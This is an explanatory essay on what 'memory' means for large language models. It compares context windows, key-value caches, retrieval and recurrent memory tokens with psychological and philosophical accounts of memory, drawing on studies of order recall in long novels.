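# Long context, memory tokens and retrieval: what counts as memory in a language model

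## How information reaches a language model, and what memory means in psychology and philosophy

A large language model takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their replies by repeating that step. Engineers, psychologists and philosophers all speak of memory in these systems, but they mean different things by it. Some mean the text that the model can take into account at one time, some a database that it can search, and some only the lasting effects of training. They disagree partly about the word and partly about what the systems can do, and separating the two takes some knowledge of how information gets into an answer.

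Suppose a user tells an assistant in March that she is allergic to penicillin. In June she has an infected tooth and asks which antibiotics dentists usually prescribe. The allergy could affect the June answer in four ways:

- The company that runs the assistant has trained the model further on the March conversation, and the fact has left its mark on the weights, the numbers that determine how the model processes any input.
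- The software around the model pastes every conversation since March into the prompt, ahead of the June question.
- The software has saved the vectors (lists of numbers) that the model computed while it processed the March conversation, and loads them again in June.
- The software searches a store of old conversations, finds the March remark and puts that passage alone into the prompt, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

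The user may get the same advice whichever route the fact took (avoid amoxicillin, which is a penicillin), so she could not identify the route from the advice. But the routes differ considerably in cost, in how long the fact stays available and in how easily anyone can correct a mistake.

### Tokens, weights and attention

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English prose has roughly four tokens for every three words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including its own output. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a window of up to 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which are a few generations old but a convenient example because their dimensions are public.

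Training sets a model's weights, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one user to the next. They can hold a surprising amount of specific text. In *Llamazip*, Dréano, Molloy and Murphy (2025) used the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 to compress books, storing only the tokens that the model failed to predict from the previous 2,048. *Frankenstein* shrank to about a twenty-seventh of its size. A fan-fiction novel that appeared after the model's release, cut to the same length, shrank only to about a quarter. The ordinary compression program gzip did about equally well on both, so simpler prose can hardly explain the gap. The likely explanation, which the researchers also give, is that *Frankenstein* was in the training data and the weights retained much of it.

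Whatever the weights lack has to come from the text in front of the model, or from vectors computed from such text, and the operation that draws on it is attention. It works as a weighted lookup. In each layer of the network, the model multiplies its current representation of a token by three matrices of weights and so obtains three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the keys of the earlier tokens like labels on drawers, and their values like what the drawers contain. An ordinary lookup opens one drawer. Attention opens all of them and mixes the contents in proportion to how well each label matches. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, writes the operation in its standard form:

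output = softmax(qKᵀ/√d) V

Here q is the query of the current token, K the matrix whose rows are the keys, V the matrix whose rows are the values, and d the number of entries in each vector. The product qKᵀ gives one score per token, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing merely because the vectors have more entries. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results are positive and add up to one.

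A toy case with d = 4 shows the arithmetic. Let the current token belong to the June question about antibiotics and have the query (2, 0, 2, 0). Three earlier tokens come from March. (The example treats "penicillin" as one token and leaves out the current token's own key.)

| Earlier token | Key | Score q·k | Score divided by √4 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| allergic | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
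| to | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| penicillin | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |

Multiplying each value by its weight and adding gives (0.24, 0.09, 0.67, 0), so two thirds of the mixture comes from "penicillin". In a real model the vectors are much longer (128 entries in Llama 3.1 8B), and many such lookups run in parallel in every layer.

### The key-value cache and its size

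A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay valid however the conversation continues. The serving software therefore keeps them in a store called the key-value cache. The model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it computes the cache for the whole prompt. In decoding, it writes the answer token by token, reading from the cache and adding to it. *Cartridges* (2025) points out that after prefill on a long document, the cache in effect serves as a representation of the document.

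It is a bulky one. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (separate sets of keys and values), and each key or value consists of 128 numbers of 2 bytes. With one key and one value per head, a single token takes up

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes.

The cache for a novel of 93,000 tokens, or about 70,000 words, thus takes up about 12.2 gigabytes. The text of such a novel takes up less than half a megabyte; the plain-text *Frankenstein* that Dréano and colleagues compressed is 441,034 bytes. The cache grows in proportion to the text. By Singh's figures, the model's weights take up 16 gigabytes, and the cache for one conversation reaches that size at around 122,500 tokens, just inside the context window.

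Newer designs store less. Qwen3.6-27B has more than three times as many weights, yet needs only 65,536 bytes per token according to *Minima-KV* (2026), because just 16 of its 64 layers keep a key and value for every token. The other 48 carry forward what engineers call a recurrent state, which stays the same size however long the text becomes. A recurrent state differs from memory tokens, which are extra vectors placed among the ordinary tokens and read through attention. Gemma 4 12B saves space with sliding-window attention, in which some layers attend only to a recent stretch of text. *Real Long-Term Memory for AI* (2026) reports a measured 36.4 kibibytes per token for it, compared with about 160 if every layer attended to the whole text.

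The text and the weights determine everything in an ordinary cache. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) proposes a personal assistant that saves the cache of every conversation. Its design relies on the fact that restoring a saved cache and appending a question is mathematically identical to having the model reread the whole text with the question at the end. This holds if the weights, the complete run of tokens from the beginning and their positions are the same, and if the arithmetic is exact. Real hardware rounds numbers, so in practice the two should agree only within a tolerance. Changing the model or tokenizer makes the saved cache invalid, but the text is still usable.

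Reusing a saved cache saves time but requires much more storage than keeping the text. Singh calculates that Llama 3 70B would need 56.9 seconds to process 128,000 tokens at the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, while moving the finished cache over a PCIe link, the usual connection inside a server, would take 0.66 seconds. Kfir and Kfir assume a user who exchanges 30,000 tokens a day with her assistant. A year of these exchanges would take up about 49 megabytes as text and 1.44 terabytes as cache for Llama 3.1 8B, so a 512-gigabyte allocation would hold about 4.3 months of cache.

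*KV-LTM* and *Real Long-Term Memory for AI* both call saved caches "long-term memory" in their titles. In Kfir and Kfir's design, however, the text is the "memory of record" and the cache only speeds up reading it. So even a single proposal can use "memory" for both the lasting record and the state the model computes from it.

### Why a model call starts afresh

In one call, a language model takes a sequence of tokens, runs it through its weights and returns probabilities for the next token. The call does not change the weights. A conversation in March therefore has no effect on a call in June unless someone supplies text from that conversation, or vectors computed from it. This is what engineers mean when they call a model stateless.

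Within a single chat, the assistant seems to follow the conversation because the software submits the whole exchange again at every turn or reuses its cache. Servers can also reuse a cache across users. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) explains that if two requests begin with identical tokens, the server can compute the cache for that opening once and use it for both. This passes no information from one request to the other, because both already contained the same opening. The paper also suggests that a publisher could compute a document's cache and give it to other people's agents. On a small model, the cache for some 3,800 tokens is a file of about 557 megabytes.

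A model call is stateless, but an assistant also includes files, a database and software that selects what goes into the prompt. When someone says "the AI remembered my allergy", that may be true of the assistant but not of the model inside it.

### Kinds of memory in psychology

Much of the vocabulary for these systems comes from the study of people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017), memory in its broadest sense covers any change in an agent's behavioural tendencies that results from its experience. Psychologists distinguish several kinds of memory within this category.

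Working memory is the capacity to hold and manipulate a few items for a short time, as when someone keeps a phone number in mind while dialling. It corresponds roughly to the short-term store in an older model by Atkinson and Shiffrin, which holds a small amount of information for up to thirty seconds. Semantic memory is memory for facts about the world, such as that Budapest is the capital of Hungary. Episodic memory is memory for particular events in one's own past, such as having given a talk in Budapest. Procedural memory is memory for skills, such as riding a bicycle, and does not depend on bringing any content to mind. Some philosophers, including Bertrand Russell, have held that only episodic memory is truly memory.

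Semantic memory can include facts about one's own past, so subject matter alone doesn't distinguish it from episodic memory. For example, a woman may know that she visited the CN Tower as a child only because her parents told her later. Her memory of that fact is semantic. An assistant that finds "user is allergic to penicillin" in its notes has, at best, the same kind of memory.

If the note had a date and recorded the exchange in which the user mentioned the allergy, whether it counted as episodic memory would depend on the definition. The psychologist Endel Tulving, who introduced the term, at first defined it by its content (what happened, where and when), and a dated log of conversations can meet that standard. He later tied episodic memory to autonoetic consciousness, the sense of travelling back in time and reliving the event, which a log does not supply. Researchers who study animals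 met the same difficulty long ago, because they cannot observe what a bird feels when it recovers hidden food. Many of them kept the content test and speak cautiously of "episodic-like" memory.

### Two theories of remembering

Philosophers have asked what distinguishes remembering from imagining or being told. The dominant answer for half a century has been the causal theory, proposed by C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher in 1966. As Michaelian and Robins summarise it in *Beyond the causal theory?*, a person remembers an event if and only if they now represent it, they experienced it when it took place, and the experience caused the present representation through a memory trace, an internal state that has preserved information about the event ever since. In their example, Roger goes to a magic show and later loses all memory of his past in an accident. If he then makes up a story that happens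 to match the show in every detail, he is not remembering, because the show did not cause the story. If he described the show to his friend Lane before the accident, and Lane now tells him about it, the show is a cause of his present idea of it. But the causal chain runs through Lane, so Roger has relearned what happened, not remembered it. Martin and Deutscher still count prompted recall as remembering, even with a great deal of outside help, so long as a trace inside the person is also at work and supplies content.

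The simulation theory drops the requirement of a causal link. Andonovski and Michaelian set out the 2016 version in *Naturalism and Simulationism in the Philosophy of Memory*. On this version, a person remembers an episode if and only if she now represents it and a properly functioning "episodic construction system", aiming at an episode from her personal past, produced the representation. The system functions properly if it is reliable, meaning that it tends to get things right under normal conditions. The case for the theory is mainly empirical. Remembering the past and imagining the future engage overlapping brain networks, people with amnesia often have trouble imagining new scenes as well, and memories routinely include details that the original experience did not contain. A reliable system might therefore build an accurate picture of an event entirely from other sources, and simulationists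 count that as genuine remembering. A 2022 revision removed the word "personal", so in principle someone could remember what happened to her grandparents in the war. Causal theorists reply that we trust witnesses because they retain what they took in at first hand. Some also point to patterns of brain activity from the original experience that play a part in recall. Andonovski and Michaelian accept that such traces may often play a part, but deny that anyone has shown them to be necessary, since the evidence comes largely from simple stimuli and short intervals.

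Neither theory was made for software, but the causal theory can be applied to the June answer. If the software pastes the March transcript into the prompt, the result depends on what counts as the rememberer. If it is the model alone, nothing in it has survived from March, and the transcript plays the part of Lane. If it is the whole assistant, including its files, the transcript is an internal record that has existed continuously since March, and it begins to look like a trace. A causal theorist could accept a saved cache as a trace even while rejecting the transcript, because the model itself produced the cache while processing the March conversation. But Kfir and Kfir's equivalence means that the cache and the transcript yield the same answer, apart from rounding. Testing the assistant's replies therefore couldn't settle whether only the cache is a trace, which suggests that the disagreement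 is about what the word "memory" means.

Reliability, by contrast, can be tested. An assistant that warned every user off penicillin because such allergies are common would be right about an allergic user only by luck. Simulationists call the human counterpart, an accurate representation produced by an unreliable process, "veridical confabulation".

### A broad definition, and where the views part

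Engineers mostly avoid these questions by defining memory by what it does. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2025), a survey, deliberately defines it broadly, as a persistent state that is written during training or use, that the system can address later, and that stably influences its outputs. For each such state, the survey records where it is stored, how long it lasts, how it is written and read, and how far it can be controlled.

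Zhang and colleagues distinguish four types of memory. If the model still gives the fact with search, tools and saved caches switched off, the memory is parametric, meaning it is stored in the weights. If the model can use the fact only while it is in the current prompt or cache, the memory is contextual. If the answer depends on a search and can cite the passage found, the memory is external. If staying consistent requires replaying events from earlier sessions, the memory is what they call procedural or episodic. They acknowledge that retrieved passages fit both the external and contextual types, because they come from an external store and end up in the prompt. A store counts as memory only if its contents enter the process of generating an answer and affect the result in a reproducible way.

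The definition is useful for designing experiments, since switching off one route at a time shows which of them carries the fact. It works less well as an account of what memory is. It requires memory to be persistent, but the survey describes contextual memory as transient. The survey also doesn't count the result of a single tool call within one turn as memory unless the system records it and replays it later, though the same sentence typed by the user would count as contextual memory. Both would be memory if influence on the output were enough, and neither would be if persistence were required.

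One disagreement about memory in language models is thus over how long a state must last. The prompt is gone when the call ends, whereas a transcript, a saved cache and the weights remain. People who call the context window memory accept a state that lasts only as long as the call (working memory, after all, lasts only seconds). Most others want a state that outlasts it.

They also disagree about who must write the stored information. A hospital might load a drug handbook into an assistant's searchable store. The handbook persists and influences answers, but the assistant did not acquire it from anything that happened to it. Those who model machine memory on human experience therefore don't count the handbook as memory. They reserve the term for records that the system makes from its own interactions.

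These ways of storing information also differ in how easily it can be revised. Suppose that in July an allergist establishes that the user is not allergic to penicillin after all. In a searchable store, a person or program can change one line. A prompt that holds the whole history now contains both statements, and the model has to work out that the later one counts. The software can rebuild a saved cache from a corrected text. The weights are the hardest to revise. Methods exist for editing single facts in them, but Zhang and colleagues report that a series of such edits readily changes other facts unintentionally.

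The strictest test of memory is whether the model itself changes, and only training passes it. Even if the model runs a search or has the entire history in its prompt, its weights when it answers in June are the same as when it read the remark in March, so on this view it has learned nothing. The test is hard to meet for facts like the penicillin allergy, because models tend to memorize word for word what recurs often in their training data, and the user mentioned the allergy only once.

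## The view that the context window is memory

A person who has read a detective novel once can often say which of two scenes came first, because she retained something of the book and the question brings part of it back. On one view, much the same thing happens within a single call to a language model. Prefill stores a key and a value for every token of the novel in the cache, and processing the question later retrieves some of those values.

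Much of the support for this view comes from when the model encodes the text. A token's key and value never depend on later text, so if the question comes at the end of the prompt, it can't affect how the model encodes the novel. A student with an open book can reread a page with the question in mind, but the model has to answer from vectors it computed before it reached the question. In that respect it resembles a person relying on a memory trace.

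The causal theory of remembering also applies more easily here than it did to the penicillin allergy. The novel produces an internal state in the model that lasts until the question arrives and supplies the content of the answer. But the theory also requires that whoever remembers an event experienced it, and it is doubtful whether a model experiences a text by processing it.

### Working memory or episodic memory

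"The context window is memory" can mean that it is the model's working memory or its episodic memory. These are different claims, since working memory holds a few items for seconds, while episodic memory can keep many events for decades.

*Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (Gong, Wan and Wang, 2024) takes the working-memory claim literally and measures the model's capacity with the n-back task, in which letters appear one at a time and the participant says whether each matches the letter n places earlier. People do this well when n is 1 and much worse when it is 3. GPT-3.5, the model tested as ChatGPT, did 50 blocks of 24 letters at each level, and its ability to tell matches from non-matches declined similarly as n increased. The researchers concluded that it had a capacity limit of about 3, strikingly similar to the human limit, and suggested that the underlying mechanisms might also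 be similar. GPT-4 did far better, but they did not test it beyond n = 3.

A sequence of 24 letters takes up a tiny part of a window that holds thousands of tokens, so the size of the window did not limit GPT-3.5 in this task. If the model had a working memory of about three items, that limit was in how well it used its context, which was much larger.

Li and Li (2024) state the episodic claim most plainly in *Memory, Consciousness and Large Language Model*. They start from Tulving's division of memory and match the weights to semantic memory and the input context to episodic memory. Their reason is that the tokens in a prompt come in an order, and the model receives information about that order. They argue that a date learned in training is only a number to the model, not a recollection of the past. They call the correspondence a conjecture. They also regard external databases as a stopgap,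 needed only because context windows were short.

Order is part of episodic memory, but order alone is not enough. The claim becomes more interesting if the model uses the order to recover particular passages in response to a cue. Researchers have looked for this both in the mathematics of attention and in the behaviour of trained models.

### Attention as a key-value memory

The mathematical case is that attention belongs to a family of models that psychologists were already using for human memory. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, trace the family back to Kohonen's correlation matrix memory, one of the earliest of its kind. It stores each item as a pair of vectors, a key k and a value v, by adding their product to a single matrix M. A query q then retrieves a mixture of values:

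M = k₁ᵀv₁ + k₂ᵀv₂ + … + kₙᵀvₙ

qM = (q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + … + (q·kₙ)vₙ

Retrieval from Kohonen's matrix is close to attention, as the three tokens from the March conversation show. "Allergic", "to" and "penicillin" had scores of 2, 0 and 4, so the matrix would return the values of "allergic" and "penicillin" in a ratio of one to two, and nothing of "to". Attention mixed the three values with weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The only difference in the retrieval rule is that attention scales the scores and applies softmax before mixing the values. Softmax needs each key stored separately, so the key-value cache grows with every pair added, whereas Kohonen's matrix stays the same size.

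Gershman and colleagues explain the reason for separate keys and values by comparing them to a book's index and text. The index helps a reader find a subject but contains little information about it, while the text is detailed but slow to search. A memory that stores keys and values separately can make the keys easy to tell apart and the values faithful to the content. They propose that the brain does something similar, with the hippocampus holding keys and the neocortex holding values. One of their arguments is that people can often tell that they know the answer to a trivia question faster than they can produce it, which would make sense if matching a query to a key were a separate step from recovering the value. How neurons might implement such a system remains an open question.

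They also argue that people forget mostly because they fail to retrieve what is still stored. In experiments by the psychologist Richard Shiffrin, people studied a series of word lists and, after each one, tried to recall the list before it. Their success depended on the length of the list they were recalling, not the length of the list after it, which suggests that the later words had not displaced the earlier ones. If this account is right, complete storage does not distinguish a context window from human memory, and the difference would be how much of the stored material a cue can retrieve.

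The problem with the key-value argument is that it applies to more than the context window. Gershman and colleagues themselves describe a result by Irie and co-workers about linear layers, a standard component of neural networks. The output of a trained linear layer equals the output of the untrained layer plus a weighted sum over all its training data, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. By that standard, the weights are also a key-value memory, and so is a searchable database. The mathematics therefore supports calling the context memory, but only in a sense that also applies to the weights and to databases.

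### Induction heads and the order of recall

A more specific comparison concerns the order in which people recall things. In a free-recall experiment, participants study a list of words and then repeat as many as they can in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to next recall a word that was near it in the list, more often a later word than an earlier one. Psychologists call these tendencies temporal contiguity and forward asymmetry.

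*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares the behaviour of induction heads with human episodic memory. An induction head is an attention head (one of the parallel lookups in a layer) that continues a pattern. If a prompt contains "light cat table water" and later "cat" again, an induction head looks up the word after the first "cat" and makes "table" more likely to come next.

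The psychological side of the comparison is the contextual maintenance and retrieval model, an influential account of free recall. It assumes that a person's mental context drifts slowly as she studies the list. When word i appears, the context changes according to

tᵢ = ρtᵢ₋₁ + βxᵢ

where t is the context vector, x is what the new word contributes, β sets the speed of the drift and ρ keeps the vector at a constant length. Words studied close together are thereby tied to similar contexts. Recalling "cat" brings back the context in which "cat" appeared, and that context is a good cue for its neighbours. It favours the later ones, because the contribution of "cat" enters the context only once "cat" has been seen.

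One kind of induction circuit can work in two corresponding steps. A head in an early layer finds the previous occurrence of the current word and retrieves its position. A head in a later layer uses that position as its query to find the word that came next. The positions serve the same function as the drifting context, but a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) can assign them all at once, while the psychological model has to update its context word by word.

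Ji-An and colleagues then checked the attention scores of real heads in 12 models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B. For the 20 strongest induction heads, the retrieval model's mean squared error was 0.11, against 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. The fitted drift speeds were in a range similar to that of human data. Disabling the 10% of heads that best fitted the retrieval model made most of the language models they tested worse at using earlier text to predict later text than disabling the same number of heads at random did.

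That last result shows that the heads matter, but the researchers acknowledge that it does not show that they matter because of their human-like bias. The bias may also have a simple origin. A language model is trained to predict the next word, and looking at what followed a word the last time it appeared helps with that. People recalling a list have no such training objective, so the similar curves could have different causes.

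### Which passage came first

Remembering a word list is very different from remembering an experience that took days. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) used a whole book, Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, which is about 93,000 tokens long. The paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, provides the best experimental evidence so far for the episodic version of the view.

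The task was to say which of two 50-word passages from the novel came first. The researchers recruited people on the reading site Goodreads who had finished the book within the previous 30 days, and kept the 97 who correctly answered at least three of four questions about the plot. Each reader judged about ten pairs, which gave 990 judgments. Two models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, received the entire novel in the prompt, followed by the question. The researchers presented each pair twice, with the labels A and B swapped the second time, to cancel any preference for one label. They compared models and readers on the same 296 pairs.

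Readers were near chance on passages close together and reliably better than chance on widely separated ones. The models followed the same pattern, reaching at least 70% accuracy on widely separated passages. The 8B model's accuracy did not differ significantly from the readers' at any distance, but the 70B model was more accurate than the readers on passages 16,000 to 24,000 words apart.

The models might have worked out the order from the plot, since a murder happens before a detective investigates it. To test this, the researchers cut the novel into blocks of four sentences and shuffled the blocks, which destroys the story but leaves every sentence intact. They made four shuffled versions and asked about 600 pairs from each. The models did about as well as before. This result also addresses the concern that the models had seen the novel in training, because they are unlikely to have seen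 the shuffled versions.

The models were therefore using something other than the story, and the researchers looked for it in the attention heads. They fed the models 60,000 random English nouns and searched each head's vectors for a single direction along which passages lined up in the order of the text. They then tested whether the same direction put passages in order in the shuffled novels and a House of Commons transcript. One head stood out in each model. When a passage reappears in the question, this head attends strongly to where the passage first occurred (64% of its attention in the smaller model, 39% in the larger) and brings back a value that indicates how far into the text that place was.

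To see whether the models relied on this value, Pink and colleagues removed it while the models processed the two quoted passages, without changing the encoding of the novel. Average accuracy dropped by 10 to 15%, to near chance. They repeated this on every head in the 8B model and found that no other head was necessary. Strengthening the signal by a factor of 1.75 raised that model's accuracy by up to 9%. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, two models from other developers, each had one such head too, though the researchers tested them only on much shorter texts.

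In a small further test, the 8B model had to put four passages from *The Picture of Dorian Gray* in order. Disabling the head cut the rank correlation with the true order from 0.31 to 0.11 for a 25,000-word excerpt, but only from 0.63 to 0.54 for a 500-word one. Apparently the model has other ways of ordering passages in a short text.

This is good evidence that the models retrieve stored information about position when a cue calls for it. The resemblance to people is harder to interpret, because a rise in accuracy with distance is what almost any blurred sense of position would produce. Suppose that someone estimates where each passage stood with a random, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 20,000 words, and then picks the one that seems earlier. If the passages are D words apart, the probability of a correct answer is

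Φ(D / (20,000 × √2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result is 51% for passages 1,000 words apart and 71% for passages 16,000 words apart. The curve would look the same whether the blur came from a fading memory or from a crude signal in an attention head.

Readers may well have used the plot where the models did not. It isn't practical to find a hundred people who would read a shuffled novel for pleasure, so there is no human result to compare with the models' performance on the shuffled versions. Pink and colleagues also say that future work needs to understand and improve agreement on individual pairs.

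The word "temporal" is also questionable, because the signal tracks position in the text. In a novel, position is a fair stand-in for the order of reading. In an assistant's prompt, though, a remark from March may come right before a question from June. The position signal would show which came first, but the model would need a written date to tell that they were three months apart.

### An open prompt and a closed book

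The readers had closed the book up to 30 days before answering, while the models still had the whole text in the prompt. Pink and colleagues acknowledge this difference, writing that attention keeps "effectively lossless access" to earlier representations, whereas human retrieval loses a good deal.

This is the most obvious objection to the comparison, and a serious one, but the models' access to the text was imprecise. Both passages appeared word for word in the prompt, so an ordinary text search could have located them and got practically every pair right. The Llama models scored far below that. Although their stored vectors were complete, they recovered the order only roughly, which is more like a person searching her memory than one looking at a page.

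*Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by many of the same researchers, found that accuracy depends heavily on the length of the text. It tested whether models could put pairs of passages in the right order, using more than 36,000 pairs from nine books. With a short relevant excerpt in the prompt, the best models ordered up to 95% of pairs correctly. With excerpts of 10,000 and 20,000 words, the three models with large enough windows averaged between 56% and 79%. For comparison, 155 people who had finished the Christie novel an average of 7.5 days earlier correctly ordered 64% of pairs of 50-word passages.

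The 2024 experiments also compared text in the prompt with retrieved text. A search program found the two stored chunks most similar to the question and put them in the prompt, the most similar first. Accuracy was only 55 to 67%, because the questions were about the order of the chunks in the book, and sorting by similarity discarded that order. On the questions where the program had found the right chunks and presented them in their original order, Llama 3 8B reached about 90%. Training two of the models further on the books made no difference to their accuracy.

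In that paper Pink and colleagues thought the context window was closer to working memory than to episodic memory, because a model can attend directly to everything in the window, while a person must retrieve a past event before attending to it. They noted that the window's capacity is far larger than that of human working memory. They also argued that accuracy in episodic memory would not fall as the sequence got longer, whereas the models' accuracy did. By 2026 they were calling the models' performance "episodic-like". By then they had also found a head that recovers the position of a passage, but the models could still attend directly to everything in the window. To that extent, the new label reflects a choice about which features of human memory to emphasize.

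### Where model recall departs from human recall

Testing people soon after they have seen the material makes the comparison fairer. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, May 2026) did this with ten memory tasks, 50 people and nine models. In one task, participants had three minutes to read a story of about 600 words, then answered ten questions, mostly about the order of events, without seeing the story again. Other tasks involved repeating digits, recognizing words that had come up before, keeping track of who had moved to which city, finding routes on a memorized map and combining ingredients according to memorized recipes. The table gives average scores for the people, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

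| Task (highest possible or tested score) | People | GPT-5.4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits repeated in order (20) | 6.88 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| Digits repeated backwards (20) | 5.90 | 20.00 | 9.08 |
| N-back, share correct (1) | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Words recognized (100) | 34.49 | 100.00 | 42.06 |
| People tracked across cities (10) | 6.79 | 8.84 | 10.00 |
| Map routes (15) | 10.98 | 15.00 | 12.88 |
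| Recipes (15) | 12.57 | 15.00 | 10.58 |
| Story questions (10) | 7.96 | 9.80 | 9.22 |

Wang and colleagues describe the models as near the ceiling on every task. That is broadly right for the stronger ones, but Llama 3 8B did worse than people on two of the tasks in the table, and one version of Qwen3 scored zero on the n-back task. The zero can hardly be a failure of memory, since guessing would have done better. Most of the other models did better than people on the n-back task, and four of the nine scored above 97%. The human-like limit that Gong and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 was evidently not a lasting feature of language models.

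The models also could not easily imitate human forgetting. The researchers told them to behave like people with limited memory, but this changed little on most tasks. GPT-5.4 still repeated 20 digits. One Qwen model started to make mistakes, but it made too many and repeated only 4.34 digits.

What worked better was to take the text away. Wang and colleagues built a version in which the model could write notes into four slots, four being a common estimate of how many chunks human working memory holds. The model then had to answer from the notes alone. Five of the nine models now repeated between seven and nine digits. On the story questions the average for GPT-5.4 fell from 9.80 to 8.58, and for most of the others to between 5.7 and 7.8. (Claude Opus 4.6 still repeated all 20 digits.)

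Even then, the models' mistakes differed from people's. When people got a sequence of digits wrong, their answer had the right length 55% of the time. For models that had only been told to forget, the figure was 87%, and these answers typically repeated the whole sequence with a digit or two changed in the middle. Models with four slots tended to repeat the beginning and leave out the rest.

These results seem to conflict with the close match between Llama 3.1 8B and the readers of Christie, but the two studies cover very different lengths of text. Models put events from a few hundred words in order better than people who have just read them, while an older model does about as well on a whole novel as people who read it up to a month ago. Accuracy in long prompts varies from model to model, and a better model would presumably outperform the readers. The match in overall accuracy may therefore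 be partly a coincidence, due to which model the researchers chose and how long the book was.

### Whether memory must have human limits

Defenders of the view can reply that none of this matters, because human limits are not part of what memory is. If a woman could repeat 20 digits after seeing them once, we would say she had an exceptional memory. This reply seems right. Recalling more than people can does not by itself disqualify a model, and the difference between its mistakes and ours is also a weak objection.

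If the reply is right that differences from human performance do not count against the view, then similarities can hardly be evidence for it. The distance effect and the forward bias of induction heads would still be interesting, but they would be no reason to call the context window memory. Defenders would have to argue instead that it functions as memory, because the model encodes a text before the question arrives, keeps the encoding and recovers the relevant part when given a cue. Pink and colleagues' interventions on single heads support that description directly, without relying on any likeness to human scores.

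Whether the context window counts as working memory or episodic memory depends on which features are considered essential. Like working memory, a context is available during a task and gone afterwards. Its capacity is much larger, though, since a person holds about four chunks in working memory and Llama 3.1's context window can hold a novel. Working memory is also supposed to make it possible to keep something in mind without writing it down, an ability that researchers test with guessing games. The context window resembles episodic memory in that a cue can recover a passage along with its position in the text.

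Lifespan is a problem for the episodic version, and appealing to exceptional memories doesn't solve it. Christie's readers could still judge the order of scenes weeks after closing the book. If the software drops the novel from the prompt and discards the cache, Llama 3.1 has only what its weights already held. A saved cache would let it answer in a later call, but the encoding would then last because the software kept a file, not because of anything in attention itself.

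## The view that memory tokens and other carried states are memory

With *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* in its prompt, Llama 3.1 stores a key and a value for every token of the novel. One can doubt that this is remembering, because the model has not had to discard any of the text. On another view, a system remembers only if it has to compress what it has read into a state of limited size and then uses that state after the text is gone.

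Engineers often name the parts of their systems as if memory tokens and other carried states were memory. In *Recurrent Memory Transformer*, Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev (2022) combine a cache of recent text with a few vectors carried over from earlier text, and suggest seeing the cache as short-term memory and the vectors as long-term memory. *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (Cabannes, Beck and colleagues, 2025) calls the key-value cache "working memory" and treats a compressed state that the model updates as it reads as long-term memory.

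The causal theory of remembering applies to a carried state in much the same way as to the key-value cache. The text is also gone, so the model cannot rely on a transcript the way Roger could rely on what his friend Lane told him about the magic show.

### Learned constants and carried vectors

"Memory token" has two meanings, and only one fits this view. In the Memory Transformer, which Mikhail Burtsev and co-workers introduced in 2020, memory tokens are extra vectors placed in front of the text. Training fixes their starting values, which are the same for every input. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) describes them as a "learned global scratchpad" that every position in the text can attend to. The memory tokens can gather information about the whole text while the model processes it, but they return to the same starting values for the next text. Some image models use the same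 device under the name "registers".

Such a token carries nothing from one text to the next. In most chat models it can't even gather information from the text that follows it, since each token attends only to earlier ones. Bulatov and colleagues point out this problem and the opposite one: vectors at the end can gather information from the text, but the text can't use them. Their Recurrent Memory Transformer therefore puts memory vectors at both ends and carries them forward:

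1. The software cuts the text into segments and places the same m memory vectors before and after the first segment.
2. The model processes the whole row. The segment's tokens can draw on the vectors in front of them, and the vectors at the end can draw on the entire segment.
3. The software keeps the model's output at the closing vectors and drops the segment.
4. It places these updated vectors before and after the next segment, and the model repeats the process.

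With Mₜ for the memory vectors and Xₜ for the tokens of segment t, this is

[Rₜ, Hₜ, Wₜ] = Transformer([Mₜ, Xₜ, Mₜ])

Mₜ₊₁ = Wₜ

where Rₜ, Hₜ and Wₜ are the outputs for the opening vectors, the text and the closing vectors. Whatever the model can still use from segment 1 when it reaches segment 9 has passed through eight such updates.

The model learns what to put in the memory vectors during training, from gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would alter the prediction error. The gradients pass back through the memory vectors into earlier segments, so an error in segment 5 can change how the model writes its memory in segment 4. Bulatov and colleagues passed them back through at most four earlier segments. Going further back improved predictions considerably, but with larger memories the training became unstable or ran out of hardware memory.

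The trained model could retain exact sequences. In one test it perfectly copied a string of characters, even when the source and copy, 360 tokens in total, were divided into as many as nine segments. Transformer-XL, an earlier design that keeps internal states for recent tokens, fell to the level of a model with no memory. The attention patterns showed the recurrent model copying the contents of its opening vectors into its closing ones, which keeps older information available for longer. With the memory fixed at 60 vectors, accuracy began to decline once sequences exceeded 720 tokens.

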